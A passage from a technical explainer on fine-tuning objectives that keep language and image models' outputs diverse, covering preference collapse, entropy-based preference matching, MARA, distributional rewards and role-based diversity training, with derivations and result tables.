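$$\frac{p^*(\text{coffee})}{p^*(\text{tea})} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{coffee})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{tea})} \times \frac{P(\text{coffee} \succ \text{tea})}{P(\text{tea} \succ \text{coffee})}$$

When the penalty weight β is 1, the target multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds that a person prefers coffee. At other weights, it first raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) notes that this power is often 10 or 100. The table shows the result when 70% of people prefer coffee.

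| Reference model suggests coffee | p* at β = 1 | p* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 98.0% |
| 20% | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 90.3% | 99.99% |

The target matches people's preferences only when β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split between the answers. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model nearly always gives one answer and the trained model does not reflect the minority's preference.

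They found that such lopsided references are common. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one of them almost all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect differences in length are partly responsible. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token answer is 87 times as likely as a 40-token one. Replacing KL with another f-divergence does not help, because the reference odds stay in the formula.

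### Deriving the entropy term

To find an objective with the right optimum, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R of each answer's probability to its reward:

$$\max_p \sum_y p(y)\,\bigl[r(y) + R(p(y))\bigr]$$

As in the earlier derivations, the derivative for each answer, here r + R(p) + pR′(p), must have the same value for every answer at the optimum. Preference matching requires p(y) to be proportional to exp(r(y)), which means that r equals ln p plus a constant. Substituting this gives

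$$\frac{d}{dp}\bigl[p\,R(p)\bigr] = -\ln p + c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(p) = -\ln p + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{p}$$

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the objective for every distribution, so they have no effect. The average of −ln p is the entropy, which leaves

$$J_{\mathrm{PM}}(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[r] + H(p)$$

A 70-to-30 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. If tea has a reward of 0, always suggesting coffee scores 0.85, an even split scores 1.12, and a 70-to-30 split scores 1.20, the maximum. The weight on entropy must be 1, because any other weight would exaggerate or flatten the split.

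The ordinary KL penalty at β = 1 contains this entropy term too, plus the average of ln p_ref, which rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Preference matching drops the ln p_ref term.

Matching labelers' preferences is a poor goal for factual questions. If 30% of labelers choose a wrong answer, a model that matches them will be wrong 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

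### Restricting the target to natural text

Dropping the reference model also removes the protection against nonsense. The smaller model in the experiments, OPT-1.3B, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. If one text in 10⁵⁰ made sense, and sensible texts scored 20 points higher than the rest, sensible texts would together get only about 5 × 10⁻⁴² of the probability.

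The same problem appeared in the experiments, where OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 after preference matching, compared with about 7 after training with the KL penalty. At a perplexity of 2,344, the model's tokens were about as unpredictable as a random pick from 2,344 equally likely ones. Llama-2-7B did much better, with perplexities of 7.15 and 5.48.

The practical version of the method sets a threshold, α, on the reference probability. It uses the entropy term above the threshold and the ordinary KL penalty below it, so the target becomes

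$$p(y) \propto \begin{cases} e^{r(y)} & \text{if } p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \ge \alpha \\ p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)} & \text{if } p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) < \alpha \end{cases}$$

Answers above the threshold keep the proportions that people prefer, whatever the value of α. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A whole answer of a hundred tokens is almost never that probable, so the software presumably applied the threshold to single tokens, a case the proof does not cover.

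Xiao and colleagues trained both models with PPO on a public set of 112,000 human comparisons. For each test prompt, they sampled two answers and calculated the preference split between those answers under the trained model and under the reward model. The preference-matching divergence is the average KL divergence between the two splits.

| Model | Training | Divergence | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
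|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Matching, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. Llama improved less at β = 0.1, where the best threshold lowered the divergence from 1.53 to 1.33. Even the improved Llama model was far from matching the reward model's preferences. A model would have a divergence of 1.57 nats if it always chose an answer that the reward model preferred only 21% of the time.

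Answers also became more than twice as long. An entropy bonus encourages this because −ln p(y) grows with every token. Many of the matched models averaged about 256 tokens, which looks like the length limit. If nearly all answers reach the limit, their lengths differ little, which alone could reduce the divergence.

Entropy fell even though the method adds an entropy term. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model's probability on likely outputs. The reported values appear to be per-token averages, so the entropy of whole answers may still have risen because the answers were longer.

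Another weakness is that the target matches preferences between exact texts, while people usually care about ideas. Suppose the reward model scores every way of suggesting coffee or tea equally, but there are ten times as many natural ways to suggest coffee as tea. The generative model would then suggest coffee ten times as often.

### Separating entropy from the reference model

Later work looked for compromises and limits. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes Soft Preference Learning, which sets the weight on entropy separately from the pull toward the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues give the optimum for an objective that combines a KL penalty of weight β with an entropy bonus of weight η:

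$$p(y) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The sum β + η determines how much the target exaggerates differences in reward, and the exponent on p_ref determines how much the reference model influences the target. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.9, if the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time, the target probability of coffee is 73%, close to the 70% of people who prefer it.

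The model can still produce nonsense, however. If a sensible text is 10²⁰ times as probable as a senseless one under the reference model, an exponent of 0.1 reduces that ratio to 100. Developers therefore have to keep η small enough for the text to stay coherent.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies a different kind of training, in which two models compete to produce the answers people prefer. It proves that no smooth way to turn preferences into payoffs makes the models match those preferences exactly. It leaves open whether adding the entropy term to such a game would help.

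### Giving every good answer the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be equally likely, even if people slightly prefer some of them or the reference model rarely gives them. Their method is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for a good reward. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

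$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\bigl[\ln p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\bigr]$$

The added term is larger for rarer answers. In the formula for p*, it cancels the reference probability exactly:

$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so every good answer gets the same weight. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

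The table applies MARA to the earlier example, in which answers A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With τ = 1, the good answers are B, C and D, and B is the anchor.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0.94 |
| MARA, β = 1 | 0.170 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 1.11 |
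| Tilt, β = 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.856 | 1.85 |
| MARA, β = 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 1.32 |
| Preference matching | 0.072 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.534 | 1.46 |

With MARA, a smaller β removes bad answers without making the good ones less varied. But the target does not account for differences in quality above the threshold. At β = 0.25 it gives D, the best answer, a third of the probability instead of 86%, and the mean reward is 1.32 instead of 1.85.

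MARA also weakens the protection against reward errors. The nonsense answer E from earlier has a mistaken reward of 3. At β = 1, the ordinary tilt gives E about 0.001% of the probability. MARA counts E as a good answer and gives it 22%. A model that never samples E won't learn to produce it, but the objective no longer keeps E's probability low. Like preference matching, MARA also treats two phrasings of one idea as two good answers.

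### MARA on numbers, chat and molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on the task described earlier, in which a 3-billion-parameter model must randomly answer 1 or 2. After ordinary training, the model had collapsed to a single answer in all but one run. In many runs with MARA, it gave both answers almost equally often while still learning the required format.

The target p* keeps the base model's ratio between the two answers, so it alone does not explain why ordinary training collapses to always answering 1, unless the base model almost never answered 2. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* describes one possible cause in the training process, in which random variation accumulates over long training and gradually degrades the target distribution.

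MARA's target may still have helped the model resist such random changes. Once the KL penalty is subtracted, the rewards of two good answers differ only by β times the difference in −ln p_θ(y). MARA therefore acts as an entropy bonus among good answers, giving a higher reward to whichever is currently rarer. If the base model answers 1 in 90% of samples and 2 in the rest, an ordinary KL penalty pulls the model toward that ratio, at which 43% of groups of eight samples contain no 2. At the even split that MARA aims for, only 0.4% do, so the 2 is less likely to disappear by chance.

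In the second test, on open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with one reward model and scored its answers to new prompts with another. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline, as in the worked example of an update. The adjusted distinct n-gram score measures diversity in wording, embedding distance measures semantic diversity, and the last column estimates how many of ten answers were meaningfully different.

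| Training | Reward on new prompts | Wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA gave the highest rewards on new prompts and the most varied wording. Semantic diversity did not improve over ordinary training and stayed below the untrained model's. The number of distinct answers rose, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version's gain is probably more than chance. The clearest improvement was in wording, as one might expect from a target that spreads probability over texts.

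The third test was drug discovery, using a language model that wrote molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, similarity to known drugs, and whether software could find a way to make the molecule. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm for this task, and allowed 10,000 reward calculations per run.

| Task | Reward threshold | REINVENT | With MARA |
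|---|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis route | 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| Any synthesis route | 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| One reaction type only | 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| One reaction type only | 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

The figures are the numbers of unique molecules above the threshold, averaged over five runs. MARA found 4% to 12% more, but the gain depended on how strongly REINVENT weighted the reward. On the last task, REINVENT found 1,488 molecules at its best setting, compared with 1,404 for MARA at its best. Measures of structural variety changed little, so MARA seems to help the model find more good molecules without making them more varied.

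### Turning a penalty on the distribution into a reward

Preference matching and MARA treat each text as a separate outcome and ignore how similar two texts are. A penalty on the whole distribution can take similarity into account. In October 2026, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, proposed Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR) for image models. DFR adds a second penalty to the usual objective:

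$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[r] - \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(p) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here 𝓡(p) is a single number for the whole distribution, such as the average similarity between two pictures. Policy gradients need a reward for each picture, so DFR uses the derivative of the penalty. If making picture x slightly more common would increase 𝓡, x gets a lower reward, and if it would reduce 𝓡, x gets a higher one. With r_𝓡 for this correction, the optimum is

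$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x) + \lambda\,r_{\mathcal R}(x;\,p^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is another exponential tilt, but p* appears on both sides of the equation because the correction depends on what else the model produces. Training therefore recalculates the correction from the current model's samples at each step.

The simplest version sets 𝓡 to half the average DreamSim similarity between two pictures. The correction for each picture is then minus its average similarity to the model's other pictures. Suppose two kinds of picture are equally common under the reference model and have nothing in common, and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, the ordinary tilt makes the better kind e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. With λ = 1, if the better kind has probability p, its effective reward is 0.1 − p, while the other kind's is −(1 − p). These are equal at p =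 0.55, so the optimum is close to a 55–45 split.

The correction keeps bad pictures in the same way. If the second kind scored 0.5 lower, it would still get about 25% of the probability. λ therefore determines how much quality the developer gives up for variety. The conditional KL penalty described earlier avoids this problem, but only for rewards that mark answers as right or wrong.

### Attraction and repulsion

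A similarity penalty pushes pictures apart without regard to where they go. The main version of DFR uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions through distances between their samples. Its correction is

$$r_{\mathrm{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\,\|x-x'\|^b \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\|x-y\|^b$$

where b is between 0 and 2. The first term is the average distance to the model's own pictures, which repels them from one another. The second is the average distance to the reference model's pictures, which attracts the model toward them.

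Suppose the reference model makes two kinds of picture equally often, 10 units apart, and the trained model makes the first kind 90% of the time. With b = 1, a picture of the first kind is on average 1 unit from the trained model's pictures and 5 units from the reference model's, so its correction is −4. For a picture of the second kind, the correction is 9 − 5 = +4. Training then makes the second kind more common until the reward gap and the KL penalty balance the correction.

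When the model matches the reference model, the two terms cancel for every picture, even a very strange one. The correction penalises strange pictures only once the model makes them regularly, whereas a KL penalty discourages them from the start. Passaro and colleagues keep a KL-style penalty on the velocity field, partly to limit drift.

They added DFR to RAM and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement. They compared models at the first checkpoint to reach a given score and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the results at a GenEval score of 0.96. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between 64 pictures for the same prompt, and drift is the Fréchet distance between the tuned model's pictures and the untuned model's. A third version of DFR penalises this Fréchet distance.

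| Training | Diversity | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| None (GenEval 0.63) | 0.302 | – |
| KL-style penalty only | 0.174 | 120 |
| With MMD | 0.196 | 111 |
| With Fréchet distance | 0.193 | 112 |
| With DreamSim similarity | 0.225 | 114 |

DFR raised diversity by 11% to 29% and reduced drift slightly. It recovered between 15% and 40% of the diversity lost in training. Full recovery may not be desirable, because mistakes add variety and more than a third of the untuned model's pictures were wrong.

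Strengthening the KL-style penalty did not produce the same result. The model reached 0.96 in all three runs at only one of the four weights tested, and at the strongest weight it did not reach 0.95. DFR took 3% to 9% longer per training step. The MMD version needed only eight reference pictures per prompt and compared pictures in the generator's compressed format, without a separate network to measure similarity.

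On a second task, rendering text, diversity was 0.258 before training, 0.192 for the best KL-only model, and 0.197 to 0.224 for the DFR models. MMD's gain in diversity was within the variation between runs, but its drift was clearly lower, at 125 compared with 137. The DreamSim version was the most diverse on both tasks but reduced drift the least, as expected from a correction that only repels.

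Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the pre-trained distribution also preserves its biases. Developers have to tune λ together with the KL weight, and the experiments covered only images.

### Bonuses for unusual outputs

Many methods reward unusual outputs directly, without deriving the bonus from a stated target. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models, whose pictures had converged on similar faces and camera angles. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), it groups the pictures for each prompt into clusters by their CLIP embeddings and gives larger bonuses to pictures in smaller clusters. The survey reports that this raised the Vendi score by 13% to 18% at the same quality.

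A picture can be unusual because it is bad. If its advantage is −0.5 and the algorithm adds a bonus of 1 for being unusual, training will make the picture more common. *GARDO* avoids this by multiplying advantages instead of adding to them, and only for pictures whose advantage is positive. In a small test problem, it found every high-reward mode, including one to which the reference model gave a tenth of the density of the others. Ordinary tilting would preserve that ratio between equally good modes. *GARDO* also skips the GRPO step of dividing advantages by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward.

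The bonus also depends on how the algorithm measures distance. In *ProteinZero*, Wang and colleagues measure diversity as the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all protein sequences in a batch. They add it to the loss as a separate term because including diversity in the reward often made training unstable.

The average distance between answers can miss collapse to a few very different modes. Here, the distance between two answers is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0 for identical answers, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

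| Six answers | Average distance | Distance to nearest answer |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies each of two unrelated answers | 0.3 | 0 |
| Three copies each of two opposite answers | 0.6 | 0 |
| Six unrelated answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A diversity score based on average distance is higher for two opposite answers, each repeated three times, than for six unrelated ones. Real text embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, but two repeated answers still score more than half as high as six different ones. The DreamSim version of DFR also uses an average and has the same weakness. MMD can avoid it because, with a suitable distance, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

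### Training numbered roles to differ

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) introduces MoDA, a method that trains one language model to behave differently depending on a short instruction such as "You are role 3". For each prompt, the model answers once in each of six roles. Each answer earns a bonus based on its distance from the most similar of the other five, so two roles that give the same answer both lose the bonus. For a question with one right answer, the user can leave out the role.

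The bonus applies only if the answer's quality score passes a threshold. Before training, the researchers score five of the original model's answers to each prompt. The threshold is the lowest of these scores plus a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the average. It adapts to the difficulty of the prompt, but it can be lenient if the fraction is small, since it starts from the worst of the five answers.

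MoDA also penalises answers that are too long, switch languages or mention the role. These are easy ways to make answers look different. For example, translating an answer can change its embedding without changing its meaning. Without the language penalty, quality fell in some runs because the model mixed languages.

Other tests confirmed that the quality check matters. Training on the diversity bonus alone gave the most varied answers but very low accuracy, and accuracy collapsed when the prompt included a role. Adding quality and diversity together worked only modestly well with a diversity weight of 1, and weights of 10 and 100 lowered accuracy in the role setting. Role prompts without training helped much less than MoDA, whose embedding diversity was 77% higher.

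### Choosing rare answers as training data

Developers can also encourage diversity without changing the loss, by choosing which answers the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced DivPO, a version of DPO that samples several answers to each prompt and scores their quality and rarity. It then pairs a rare, high-quality answer as the chosen one with a common, low-quality answer as the rejected one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) therefore classifies DivPO as a data selection method.

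The DivPO paper argues that raising β is a poor alternative because it also keeps the model closer to the original, whose outputs people like less. But DivPO's pair selection changes the effective target in a way that is hard to state. The two responses in a pair differ in both quality and rarity, so the model learns an implicit reward that mixes the two in proportions that depend on the data.

*Forty Shades of Blue* compares MoDA with DivPO and with DARLING, which multiplies quality by a learned diversity score. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. Diversity is measured as embedding distance, and the last column is average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, which the model answers without a role.

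| Method | Open-ended chat: diversity | Hypotheses: diversity / quality | Research ideas: diversity / quality | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 | 0.144 / 4.03 | 0.155 / 4.25 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.203 | 0.222 / 3.44 | 0.541 / 2.33 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.198 / 3.89 | 0.233 / 3.96 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.547 / 3.80 | 0.176 / 3.96 | 73.2% |

MoDA produced much more diverse outputs than the other methods on open-ended chat and scientific hypotheses, though the quality of the hypotheses fell slightly. It hardly helped when the model had to propose new research papers. DARLING's outputs were highly diverse on that task but much lower in quality, so some of that diversity was probably not useful.

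The results with written reasoning suggest that MoDA's bonus can also reward irrelevant answers. Diversity on open-ended chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909, so answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of about 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues had found a median of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts, although they may have used a different embedding model. The MoDA researchers did not score the quality of these chat answers directly, but on another set of creative prompts, where they did score it, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

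An example from the paper shows both the benefit and the risk. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books: *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Midnight Library*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Night Fire*. However, four of these have "Night" or "Midnight" in the title, and *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel, is a doubtful answer to the question.
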